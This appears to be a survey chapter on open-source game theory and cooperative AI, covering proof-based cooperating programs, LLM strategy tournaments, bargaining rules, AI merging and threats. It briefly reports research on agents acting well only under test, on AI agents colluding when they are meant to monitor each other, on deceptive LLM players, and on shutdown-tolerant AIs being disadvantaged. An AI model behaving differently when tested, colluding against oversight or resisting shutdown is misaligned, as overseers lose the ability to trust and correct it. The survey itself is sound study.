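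Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each one's choice depends on the other's and mutual defection also looks consistent. The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. A system of axioms usually cannot prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" about a particular statement. Löb's theorem says that when it can, it can also prove the statement itself.

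Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The first program's code shows that if B is provable, then A is true. The second program's code shows that if A is provable, then B is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so by step 1 both are true.
3. The axioms are strong enough to prove step 2. They therefore prove "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are true."
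4. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "A and B". Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates.

The argument depends on what the programs do, so two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. It also does not require unlimited computing power. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that check only proofs up to some length, and showed that two such programs cooperate if the limit is high enough.

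It is crucial that FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell also studied the reverse, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. When two such programs meet, each finds a proof, by Löb's theorem, that the other will defect, so both defect, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's.

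Until recently, nobody knew what would happen if this program met a FairBot with the same limit on proof length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved the problem for a specific system of axioms in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. Since nothing can exploit FairBot, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

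FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could get 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows what the program on the left gets in the running game.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
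|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

For its second proof, PrudentBot adds to Peano arithmetic the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs this axiom to predict that FairBot will defect against a program that always defects. FairBot defects in that case because it finds no proof of cooperation, so PrudentBot must prove that no such proof exists. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this without also proving its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed to be impossible.

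### Seeing only part of the procedure

Agents rarely have complete access to each other's code. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that a single number measuring how similar the agents' policies are can be enough. Their main example uses the payoffs of the running game. Each principal chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the difference it perceives is no greater than that threshold. The perceived difference is the distance between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

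If both principals choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate and each gets 3. If Row's principal lowers its threshold to 0.75, the true difference becomes 0.25. Row then cooperates only if its error is at most 0.5, which happens half the time, and Column cooperates only if its error is at most 0.75, which happens three-quarters of the time. Row gains 0.5 from cooperating less but loses 0.75 because Column also cooperates less, so its average payoff falls to 2.75. Raising the threshold above 1 doesn't help, since Row already always cooperates and Column would see a larger difference.

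Two thresholds of 0.4 are also an equilibrium, in which each agent cooperates 40% of the time. So are thresholds at which both always defect. With a suitable measure of similarity, an equilibrium can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it can secure for itself, much as in Tennenholtz's theorem. But Oesterheld and colleagues found conditions under which the best equilibria give both players the same payoff in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. One condition is that a policy looks at least as similar to its own copy as to any other policy. Under this condition, a principal getting less than the other could do better by copying the other's policy.

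Duclaux and colleagues identified when partial information is of no use. Suppose each principal could always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes a different action. The opponent cannot react to the replacement, so each principal is free to pick the best action against whatever the opponent does. If neither program randomises, only Nash equilibria of the original game can then last. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of testing a program on sample inputs. If the program can tell a test from a real interaction, it may behave well only in the test.

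This result also explains why a visible utility function is not enough by itself. If an agent with a given utility function could be using any decision procedure, it can change its procedure without changing what others see, and the Prisoner's Dilemma again ends in mutual defection. Visible assurance preferences can support cooperation only because the agents also know each other's decision procedure, which is to do what is best by one's own utility function.

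Duclaux and colleagues found that giving programs more information about each other's behaviour supports more cooperation. They used the running game with 1 subtracted from every payoff, and eight programs, including an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and a FairBot with limited proofs. Each program receives a signal that gives probabilities for which of the eight it is facing. It cooperates if the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with add up to at least a threshold, called its caution. Transparency is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent that the signal removes.

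For each level of caution, full cooperation was an equilibrium only at or above a threshold level of transparency. With a caution of 0.8 and signals based on how programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation was an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it when more successful programs became more common. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the signals were based on similarities in the code. For programs that required certainty, the threshold was full transparency.

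These results look more encouraging than the evolutionary ones, in which cooperation was unstable whenever agents sometimes failed to see each other's preferences. But the simulated populations contained only eight programs, and no new ones could enter. The sharp thresholds also depend on the outcomes Duclaux and colleagues assumed for two of the pairings, because the actual outcomes depend on an open problem about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but no longer through a single threshold. This kind of cooperation is unwelcome when AI agents are supposed to check one another, because it amounts to collusion.

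### Learning to cooperate with a transparent opponent

An equilibrium in programs is of little use if agents never find it. In early experiments, *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) had pairs of agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly and adjust their behaviour after each round. Each agent could predict its opponent's action and respond to the prediction, as Oesterheld's simulating program does.

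Agents that adjusted only to their opponent's current behaviour learned to defect. Even when they started close to Oesterheld's program, cooperation decayed after a few hundred rounds. Against a partner that almost always returns cooperation, an agent does slightly better by cooperating whatever it predicts, because any predicted defection could set off retaliation. But once it cooperates unconditionally, its partner can safely defect. Agents that considered how their own behaviour would affect what their opponent learned next averaged close to the payoff from mutual cooperation.

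The same methods worked badly in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. An agent that looked further ahead could often train its opponent to give way. When both agents tried this, some versions of the method led both to drive straight on, each expecting the other to swerve. The agents prefer different equilibria, and being able to predict each other does not remove that conflict.

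Oesterheld and colleagues later trained neural networks that could see only how similar they were, in a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma where full cooperation is worth −1 to each and full defection −5. Networks that started from random settings learned to defect in all 26 runs. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against both a copy of itself and a random opponent, 26 of 28 pairs settled on partial cooperation. The average payoff was about −2.8. Cooperative equilibria therefore exist, but ordinary learning tends not to find them without help such as this initial training.

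### Language models that read programs and strategies

Language models make it practical to read an opponent's procedure without a formal proof. But capability alone doesn't make them cooperate in a one-shot dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in games including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Traveler's Dilemma, and found that recent models consistently defected in the unmodified games. These models could see the payoffs but not each other's procedures.

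In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand strategic code. Given one of 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a model had to predict whether the program would cooperate ten times in a row with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models were less accurate when the programs made random choices. Newer models can do much more. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics that Duclaux and colleagues used to establish how their programs play against each other.

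Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read their opponent's code. They told some copies of the model to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. Before each of ten rounds of programming, a copy could study its opponent's previous program. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In simulated competition between the three types in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both the honest type and the deceptive type were stable once common. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

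It is hard to tell how much of this cooperation came from reading code. The programs played each other for ten turns at a time, so they could also respond to what their opponent had just done. They increasingly did so, and inspected their opponent's code less after the first round. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to rewrite an agent's program in response to its opponent's code. It reports success in coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where agents have less reason to exploit each other than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

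*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces programs with strategies written in ordinary language. One player, the dictator, reads the other's strategy and then either splits a sum equally or keeps it all. Every pair of strategies is matched twice, so that each is the dictator's once. A language model reads both strategies and decides what the dictator's requires. Because each extra dollar matters less to a player that already has more, a player gains about five times as much utility from receiving half the sum as it loses by giving half away.

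In a tournament of nine strategies, the seven conditional ones took the top seven places. The strategy that always shares came eighth, and the one that always keeps everything came last, since only the unconditional sharer shared with it. The winner shares if and only if the other strategy would share with it. When it plays against itself, this rule is consistent with both copies sharing and with both refusing. Löb's theorem is not available to settle which happens, but the language model's answer was that it should share.

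Glass's tournament is also relevant to whether agents should exploit unconditional cooperators, as PrudentBot does. Where everyone cooperates, unconditional cooperators do just as well as conditional ones, so their share of the population can grow by chance, and a defector that arrives later will have more of them to exploit. The runner-up in the tournament prevents this by refusing to share with anyone who shares with exploiters. Another strategy instead protects unconditional cooperators by treating each opponent as that opponent would treat an unconditional cooperator. Both strategies cooperate with their own kind but refuse to share with each other.

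A language model can recognise a cooperative strategy however its author words it, which CliqueBot could not do. But it can also misread a strategy, and the strategy's author can then lose a share worth five times what the giver gives up. In Glass's set-up, the judge also carries out each strategy as written. Outside such a tournament, an agent that reads another's strategy has to find out whether the other will follow it.

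## How can agents with different known preferences settle on one joint outcome?

Two agents who see each other's utility functions and trust each other to keep an agreement may still want different agreements. Bargaining theory, the part of game theory that deals with this problem, has assumed visible preferences from the start. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two rational people of equal bargaining skill, assumes that "each has full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other," and works out what each should expect to get. Others have since defended different answers, so agents who know everything about each other's preferences may still disagree about what is fair. They could instead merge into one agent with a joint utility function, but they would have to agree on how much weight it gives each of them.

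### Four rules for one problem

Suppose that Row and Column can choose one of three joint plans. Plan A gives Row 0 and Column 6, plan B gives them 6 and 4, and plan C gives them 12 and 0. If they fail to agree, each gets 0 (their disagreement point). They can also agree to draw lots. An even draw between A and B, for example, is worth 3 to Row and 5 to Column.

On a graph of the two utilities, the efficient agreements form two straight lines, one from (0, 6) to (6, 4) and the other from (6, 4) to (12, 0). The lines meet at plan B, their outer ends are plans A and C, and every other point is a draw between B and one of those two plans. Draws between A and C are inefficient. For example, an even draw gives Row 6 and Column 3, so plan B is better for Column and just as good for Row.

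Four well-known rules pick four different points:

- The Nash rule multiplies the agents' gains over the disagreement point and picks the agreement with the largest product. Plan B has a product of 6 × 4 = 24, and no draw does better.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule starts from the most that each agent could get, here 12 for Row and 6 for Column. It gives both agents the same fraction of their maximum, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Here it is 4/7.
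- The equal-gains rule gives both agents the same gain over the disagreement point, again as large as possible.
- The total-utility rule picks the agreement with the largest sum.

| Rule | Agreement | Row | Column | Agreement if Column's utilities are multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Plan B | 6 | 4 | Plan B |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | B with probability 6/7, C with 1/7 | 6.86 | 3.43 | The same draw |
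| Equal gains | B with probability 3/4, A with 1/4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | B with probability 26%, C with 74% |
| Total utility | Plan C | 12 | 0 | Plan A |

Multiplying Column's utilities by 10 doesn't change its preferences, but it changes the outcomes that two of the rules select. The total-utility rule switches from Column's worst plan to its best. Under the equal-gains rule, Column's utility falls from 4.5 to 1.04 on its original scale, while Row's rises from 4.5 to 10.43, because each unit on Column's original scale now counts as 10. Agents who see only each other's preferences therefore can't use either rule until they agree on a common scale.

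The rules differ less when money is involved. Nash showed that his rule gives both bargainers equal profits if they value money linearly and can pay each other. In the earlier example of a painting worth $50 to the seller and $70 to the buyer, the price would be $60. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same price, and so does the equal-gains rule if the agents measure their gains in dollars. When gains are measured this way, the total-utility rule does not determine the price, because the total gain is $20 at any price.

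### The axioms behind the rules

Nash did not simply propose multiplying the gains. The rule follows from four conditions, or axioms, which Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out as follows:

- Efficiency: the agreement is Pareto-efficient.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two agents would leave the problem unchanged, they get equal utilities.
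- Scale invariance: changing the zero or unit of an agent's utility function does not change the agreement.
- Independence: if some possible agreements disappear but the chosen one is still available, the agents still choose it.

The three plans can illustrate the proof. Dividing Row's utilities by 6 and Column's by 4 turns plans A, B and C into (0, 1.5), (1, 1) and (2, 0). These pairs all belong to a larger problem in which the agents could have any pair of utilities, zero or higher, that adds up to 2 or less. The larger problem is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry require (1, 1). That pair is also available in the smaller problem, so by independence the agents should choose it there too. By scale invariance, they can then convert back to the original numbers, which gives plan B.

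The same steps work for any such problem in which the agents can draw lots. Once utilities are rescaled so that the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1), no other agreement can have utilities that sum to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that picked it with a small probability and (1, 1) otherwise would have a product above 1.

Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms. Suppose plan C changes to give Column 3 instead of nothing. For any utility Row might get, Column can now get at least as much as before, and often more. But the Nash rule now selects plan C, which has a product of 36, and Column's utility falls from 4 to 3.

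Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that their rule follows from efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and a fourth axiom, which replaces independence and prevents this result. Under this axiom, if the most Row could get stays the same, and Column can get at least as much as before at every utility level for Row, Column must not end up worse off. When plan C improves, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Row 8 instead of 6.86 and Column 4 instead of 3.43.

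In return, their rule violates independence. Suppose a law forbids any draw that gives plan C more than a one-half chance. The original Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement gives plan C only a one-seventh chance, so the law still allows it. But the law lowers Row's highest possible utility from 12 to 9, so the rule now picks plan B. Row is worse off because of a ban on agreements that the rule would not have chosen anyway. Repealing the law would give the agents more options but reduce Column's utility from 4 back to 3.43.

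The equal-gains rule never harms an agent when new options appear. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended it to groups of any size and proved that, given some other weak axioms, only rules of this kind have that property. These rules require agents to compare their utilities, so agents must choose between avoiding such comparisons and ensuring that nobody has a reason to oppose new options.

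In Nydegger and Owen's *Two-Person Bargaining*, thirty pairs of subjects bargained under three sets of conditions. Their agreements fitted the axioms of symmetry and independence but consistently violated scale invariance. Nydegger and Owen suggest that people compare each other's utilities whenever they can.

The Nash rule also gives agents a reason to change their visible preferences. In Kıbrıs's example, the European Union and a country that wants to join it negotiate the tariff *t*, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on imports from the Union. If the talks fail, each side's utility is 0. If the Union's utility is 1 − *t* and the country's is *t*, the Nash rule sets the tariff at 1/2. If the country is more averse to risk, with a utility of √*t*, the tariff falls to 1/3. The more risk-averse country could therefore gain by visibly adopting the utility function *t* before the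 talks. Judged by its original function, its utility would rise from 0.58 to 0.71.

### When agents prefer different rules

Each rule has merits, and no theorem shows which axiom to give up. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when AI agents follow different rules. In its example game, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing unless they choose the same one.

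| | Column: Bach | Column: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the highest total payoff, 5, while Stravinsky is best for whoever is worse off. If they toss a fair coin that both can see and go together to the concert it selects, they get 3 and 1.5 on average, which gives the largest product of average payoffs. If Row maximizes the total and Column does what is best for whoever is worse off, Row goes to Bach, Column goes to Stravinsky, and each gets 0, even though they know each other's payoffs and are both trying to be fair.

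This problem does not arise if the game is symmetric. If Bach were worth 3 and 2 to the two players, and Stravinsky 2 and 3, the coin toss would satisfy every impartial rule. Impartial rules can also exclude some demands in asymmetric games. Suppose one equilibrium gives the players 15 and 10 and the other gives them 1 and 11. Both are efficient, but the second has a lower total, is more unequal, and leaves the worse-off player with less. Stastny and colleagues argue that no impartial rule would rank the second higher.

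They then trained pairs of AI agents by trial and error in four games and matched some of them with agents from other pairs. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar coin-collecting game, agents from different pairs usually cooperated. In the repeated concert game and an asymmetric version of the coin game, agents did somewhat worse with new partners that pursued the same measure of joint welfare, and much worse with those that pursued a different one. In the asymmetric coin game, some agents also treated a partner's different standard of fairness as defection and punished it.

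To reduce these failures, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable rules. When an agent detected that its partner was following a different rule, it picked again at random from its own list. It punished only behaviour it still classified as defection. In the concert game, coordination then failed only when the two lists had no rule in common.

But a flexible agent is easier to exploit. Suppose that each player in the concert game accepts either both rules or only the one it prefers. If two flexible players end up following each rule half the time, the results are:

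| | Column accepts both rules | Column insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row accepts both rules** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Row insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The players' conflict over outcomes has now become a conflict over which principles to accept. As in the Greek debt example, each player does best by insisting if the other is flexible, and by being flexible if the other insists.

*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* warns that two AI developers could each train agents to behave fairly by their own standards and still produce agents that fail badly when they interact. It suggests that developers agree beforehand on a shared standard for judging proposals in the most dangerous interactions, and on penalties for departing from it. The developers would still have to bargain over that standard, but they could do so before their agents could cause harm.

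### Accepting less than a fair share

Agents may also meet without having agreed on a rule. In the problem with three plans, suppose Row thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement is fair, which gives Row 6.86 and Column 3.43, while Column thinks each should get 4.5. If each refuses to accept less than what it considers fair, both get nothing. But if Row always gave in, anyone who could see this would have a reason to adopt a more demanding idea of fairness.

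Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a compromise in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. An agent should accept less than it considers its fair share only if the other agent also gets less than it would have got under the agreement the first agent considers fair. Row can therefore accept an agreement that gives it 4.4 and Column 3.4, because Column would have got 3.43 under the agreement Row considers fair. Column can accept it too, because Row would have got 4.5 under the agreement Column considers fair.

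This agreement is much better than nothing, but it is wasteful, since plan B would give them 6 and 4. Neither can accept plan B under the principle, because each would judge that it got less than its fair share and that the other got more than it deserved.

Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful version in the discussion that followed. Each agent gets exactly what the other considers its fair share, so Row gets 4.5 and Column gets 3.43. Column can't gain or lose by exaggerating, because its own share depends only on what Row thinks is fair. If Column claimed that the fair agreement was 3 for Row and 5 for itself, Row would get 3 and Column would still get 3.43. A slightly spiteful Column would make that claim, and an indifferent one might.

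Yudkowsky's version avoids this by having each agent let the other have less the further its own payoff falls below what it considers fair. An agent that considered 100 each fair might accept 98 if the other got 99, or 96 if the other got 98. In the example, suppose each agent lets the other have 0.1 less for every 1 that its own payoff falls below its fair share. The best agreement that both accept is then 4.37 for Row and 3.18 for Column. If Column exaggerated as before, it would get 3.02, so exaggerating would now reduce its own payoff as well as Row's.

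The reduction has to leave the other agent worse off given its other opportunities. Selling someone half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price doesn't penalize them if they can buy the other half from another seller on the same terms. The proposal also takes each agent's idea of fairness as given. Yudkowsky calls the fair point a "magical" solution, because there is no accepted way to calculate it when utilities have no common scale.

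### Merging into one agent

Agents that expect to face many decisions together might prefer not to bargain over each one. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares AI systems with companies, which can cooperate by trading or by merging. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that some deals will fail because each side has private information. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company's managers and employees still have their own interests, and the company has to keep paying to control them.

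Two AIs could avoid both problems by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then transferring all their resources and information to it. They would have to check the new AI's goals only once, while building it, which Dai thought would be much easier than checking the code of an existing AI. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. Agents that could not merge in this way might each modify themselves to pursue the same combined goal, but they might need a trusted third party to enforce the deal, and there would be no third party once only two groups were left.

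In a later essay, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai responds to the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that advanced AIs might respect human property because they would need the same laws to keep peace among themselves. In Dai's view, AIs that could merge would not need those laws. Dai also argues that an AI that lets humans shut it down might be unable to merge with one that does not, which would put the safer AI at a disadvantage.

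John Harsanyi gave the main argument for using a weighted sum in 1955. His theorem has three premises:

- Each agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy them too.
- If every agent is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the agents' utility functions, plus an arbitrary constant. By the third premise, the group's utility for a lottery can depend only on how good the lottery is for each agent. By the first two, the utility of an even draw between two lotteries must be halfway between the utilities of those lotteries, both for each agent and for the group. Only a weighted sum has this property for every possible draw. Ensuring that all the weights are positive requires a stronger third premise, that the group prefers any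 lottery that is better for someone and worse for no one.

The theorem does not specify what the weights should be. Suppose Row's and Column's weights add up to 1. A merged agent chooses plan A if Row's weight is below 1/4, plan B if it is between 1/4 and 2/5, and plan C if it is above 2/5. So Row and Column still have to bargain, but over weights instead of plans.

### Alice, Bob and the cake

Sometimes no weights give the merged agent a reason to choose the outcome the original agents want. If Row's weight is exactly 2/5, the merged agent is indifferent between plan B, plan C and every draw between them. It might carry out the Kalai–Smorodinsky draw, but it has no reason to prefer that draw to plan C, which gives Column nothing.

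In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo made this a general objection to merging. Suppose Alice and Bob each value every additional cake as much as the first. If their merged agent gives one of them more weight, it will give that person all the cake. With equal weights, every division of ten cakes scores 5, so the smallest bribe could persuade the agent to give all ten to Alice. Alice and Bob might want the merged agent to value fairness between them, but a weighted sum of their utilities can't represent that preference.

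One reply is that Alice and Bob can toss a coin before they merge, and then create an agent that cares only about the winner. Because both value cake linearly, an even chance of ten cakes is as good for each of them as five cakes for certain. Row and Column could likewise reach the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement by first drawing lots to decide which plan their merged agent would pursue. Ngo points out that Alice and Bob, as a pair, would then prefer the toss to either of its results, which no expected-utility maximiser does. This is a problem for Harsanyi's second premise, but it doesn't make the toss a bad deal, because Alice and Bob each get the even chance they agreed to and the agent they create afterwards satisfies all the axioms.

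Another reply is that exact ties are unlikely because one person's cakes usually take more ingredients than the other's. Suppose there is an equal chance of having enough ingredients for either 12 of Alice's cakes or 10 of Bob's, or for either 10 of Alice's or 12 of Bob's. If Alice and Bob split the ingredients equally, each would get 5.5 cakes on average. An agent with equal weights would bake only the cakes that took fewer ingredients, and each would get 6 on average. But if Alice's cakes always took fewer ingredients, Bob would never get any, so he would demand a higher weight before merging. Linear utilities are also unusual. If each extra cake were worth less than the last, as is true for most people, an agent with equal weights would normally give some cake to both.

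Ngo accepts that these replies work under ideal conditions, but thinks they fail when the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Alice and Bob can't foresee every decision their merged agent will face, so they can't be sure the weights they choose will keep serving both of them. The loser of a coin toss also gets nothing from the deal and has a strong incentive to renege. Dai's kind of merger reduces this danger, because the loser has already handed over its resources and has little left to fight with. But before giving up everything, an agent would have to be very confident in the new agent, and confident that it had seen its partner's real utility function.

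Ngo would rather have agents keep some power of their own and adopt procedures that each has an incentive to follow, such as having one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. These procedures can waste some of the possible gains, much as democracies accept slower decisions in return for trust. Ngo favors them partly because agents can lie about what they want. Agents cannot do this if their utility functions are visible, but they could still adopt greedier ones before the merger, as the cautious country in Kıbrıs's example could adopt a bolder one. They would also still have an incentive to renege.

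### Agents with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch (2017) showed in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that when they disagree, an efficient merged agent can't keep its weights fixed.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Unlike Ngo's pair, each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20, so sharing gives the higher total. They know the robot will see the cake with either a red or a green tint. Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The colour doesn't affect how much they enjoy the cake.

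If the robot always divides the cake equally, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose instead that it gives everything to Alice when it sees red and everything to Bob when it sees green. Alice thinks red has a probability of 0.9, so she expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Bob thinks the same of green, so he also expects 27. Both prefer this policy because it is in effect a bet that each expects to win.

A robot with fixed weights can't do as well for both of them. If Alice's share of the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always divides the cake equally. Above 2/3 it gives her everything, and below 1/3 it gives her nothing. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of these divisions tie, but Critch proved that no way of breaking the tie helps. Whatever the weights, at least one of them expects less than 27.

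The robot can carry out the bet by multiplying each person's weight, after each observation, by the probability that person gave to what the robot saw. If the weights start equal and the robot sees red, it multiplies Alice's by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Alice then has 90% of the total weight and gets the whole cake. Critch proved that every efficient policy for two such people has this form. Under such a policy, the robot uses each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for that person, and gives more weight over time to whoever predicts better. If the two have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change and the policy reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

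How agents merge therefore affects how much each can expect to gain. In 2008, Dai suggested that a merged AI should average the original AIs' beliefs as well as their utility functions. A robot that did this with equal weights would think red and green equally likely and would always divide the cake equally. Alice and Bob would each expect a utility of 20, although both could have expected 27.

The weights can shift a long way. If the robot made a second observation about which Alice and Bob disagreed as strongly, and Alice was right both times, her weight would be 81 times Bob's. Bob accepted this risk because he expected to be right, but after losing he would want to renege, like the loser of the coin toss. It is also debatable whether the bet is good for them at all, because they can't both be right about the tint. Someone who thought the two colours equally likely would expect the bet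 to give each of them 15, less than the 20 they would get from sharing.

Critch's theorem does not determine the starting weights. Even a policy that maximised Alice's utility and ignored Bob's would be efficient, but Bob would never agree to it. The theorem also assumes that Alice's and Bob's beliefs are common knowledge, and that the two still disagree after taking each other's opinions into account. To merge efficiently, agents therefore need to observe their partners' beliefs as well as their utility functions.

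## How can known preferences be used for threats, and what limits the damage?

The bargaining rules described so far take the disagreement point as given. But an agent may be able to get a better agreement for itself by threatening to make disagreement worse for the other side. Seeing the other side's utility function helps it choose what to threaten.

### Threats that move the disagreement point

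Nash extended his bargaining theory to threats in 1953. In his model, each agent first commits to a threat, which it must carry out if they fail to agree. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the agents then reach the agreement selected by the Nash rule.

Suppose Row and Column can divide $100, value money linearly, and get nothing if they walk away. The Nash rule gives each $50. Now suppose Row commits to burning down Column's orchard if they do not agree. Burning it would cost Row $10 and Column $40, so the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−10, −40). Agreement is now worth $150 more in total than disagreement. The Nash rule splits this gain equally, so Row gets −10 + 75 = $65 and Column gets −40 + 75 = $35.

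When agents can pay each other like this, a threat raises the threatener's share by half the difference between the harm to the target and the cost to the threatener. Row therefore needs to know what Column cares about. Suppose Row could instead burn Column's library, which would also cost Row $10 but which Column values at only $5. That threat would reduce Row's share to $47.50. If Row could not see Column's utility function, it might well threaten the library.

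Column can make threats too. Suppose it can destroy $30 worth of Row's equipment at a cost of $5 to itself. The table shows how much of the $100 Row gets, and Column gets the rest.

| | Column makes no threat | Column threatens the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| **Row makes no threat** | $50 | $37.50 |
| **Row threatens the orchard** | $65 | $52.50 |

Each agent does better by making a threat, whatever the other does, but the two threats nearly cancel out. In Nash's model, the agents always reach an agreement, so neither carries out its threat. In practice, an agent may commit to a threat and then find that its target does not give in.

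### Threats, warnings and refusals

If the talks failed, Row would rather keep its $10 than burn the orchard. Column can see this from Row's utility function, so it can ignore the threat unless Row has bound itself to carry it out, for example by adopting a desire for revenge. A warning needs no such commitment. If Row says that it will do business with someone else unless they agree, and Column can see that Row would want to do this anyway, Column has every reason to believe it.

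Refusing an unfair offer looks more like a threat, because the agent that refuses also loses money. If Row offers Column $10 and Column refuses, both get nothing. But the refusal leaves Row no worse off than if the two had never met, whereas burning the orchard would leave Column $40 worse off.

People refuse unfair offers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can only accept or reject. A responder who cared only about money would accept even a tiny share, but *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* points out that people in experiments often settle on an equal split.

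The distinction isn't always clear, because it depends on what share is fair, and agents may disagree about that. If Column refused anything less than $90, Row would be no worse off than if they had never met, but could reasonably complain of extortion.

### Preferences against giving in

Suppose a blackmailer demands $30 and threatens damage that would cost the target $80. Carrying out the threat would cost the blackmailer $10. If the blackmailer has committed itself to carrying out the threat when refused, a target with ordinary preferences will pay. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI that anticipates this and visibly changes its own preferences so that giving in to blackmail has an enormous disutility. A blackmailer that sees this before committing itself expects to lose $10 by making the threat, so it leaves the AGI alone.

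Here are the results in dollars, with the target's first and judged by its original utility function.

| | Blackmailer does not commit | Blackmailer commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Target is willing to pay** | 0, 0 | −30, 30 |
| **Target has a preference never to pay** | 0, 0 | −80, −10 |

In each column, the target does at least as well by being willing to pay. A preference never to pay can help only if it leads the blackmailer not to commit. It won't deter someone who wants to cause the damage anyway, or who would accept a loss of $10 to frighten other victims. It may also fail if the blackmailer is unsure what the target wants. A blackmailer who thinks the target will refuse with probability *r* expects 30(1 − *r*) − 10*r* from committing, and so commits whenever *r* is below 3/4.

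A target that adopts the preference after the blackmailer has visibly committed itself only raises its own loss from $30 to $80. The target might refuse anyway, reasoning that agents known to refuse receive fewer threats, but that policy would have protected it only if the blackmailer had known about the policy before committing.

If a blackmailer commits to a threat at the same moment its target commits to refusing, the blackmailer carries out the threat and both lose. Each side therefore wants to commit first, which can lead to a commitment race. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in its 2026 agenda for research on AI conflict. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but verifying what the other has done takes time. Each may lock in its demand before learning that the other has done the same.

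An AI that is known to drop its demand when another AI has made an incompatible one might avoid conflict, but it would also give others a reason to make high demands. Each AI might therefore prefer to commit to its demand unconditionally, despite the risk that the demands will be incompatible.

Visible preferences also let blackmailers demand that victims change their preferences. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a villain with a brain scanner threatens to shoot someone unless they change their utility function. Without the scanner, the victim could pretend to have changed it.

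### Making conflict harmless

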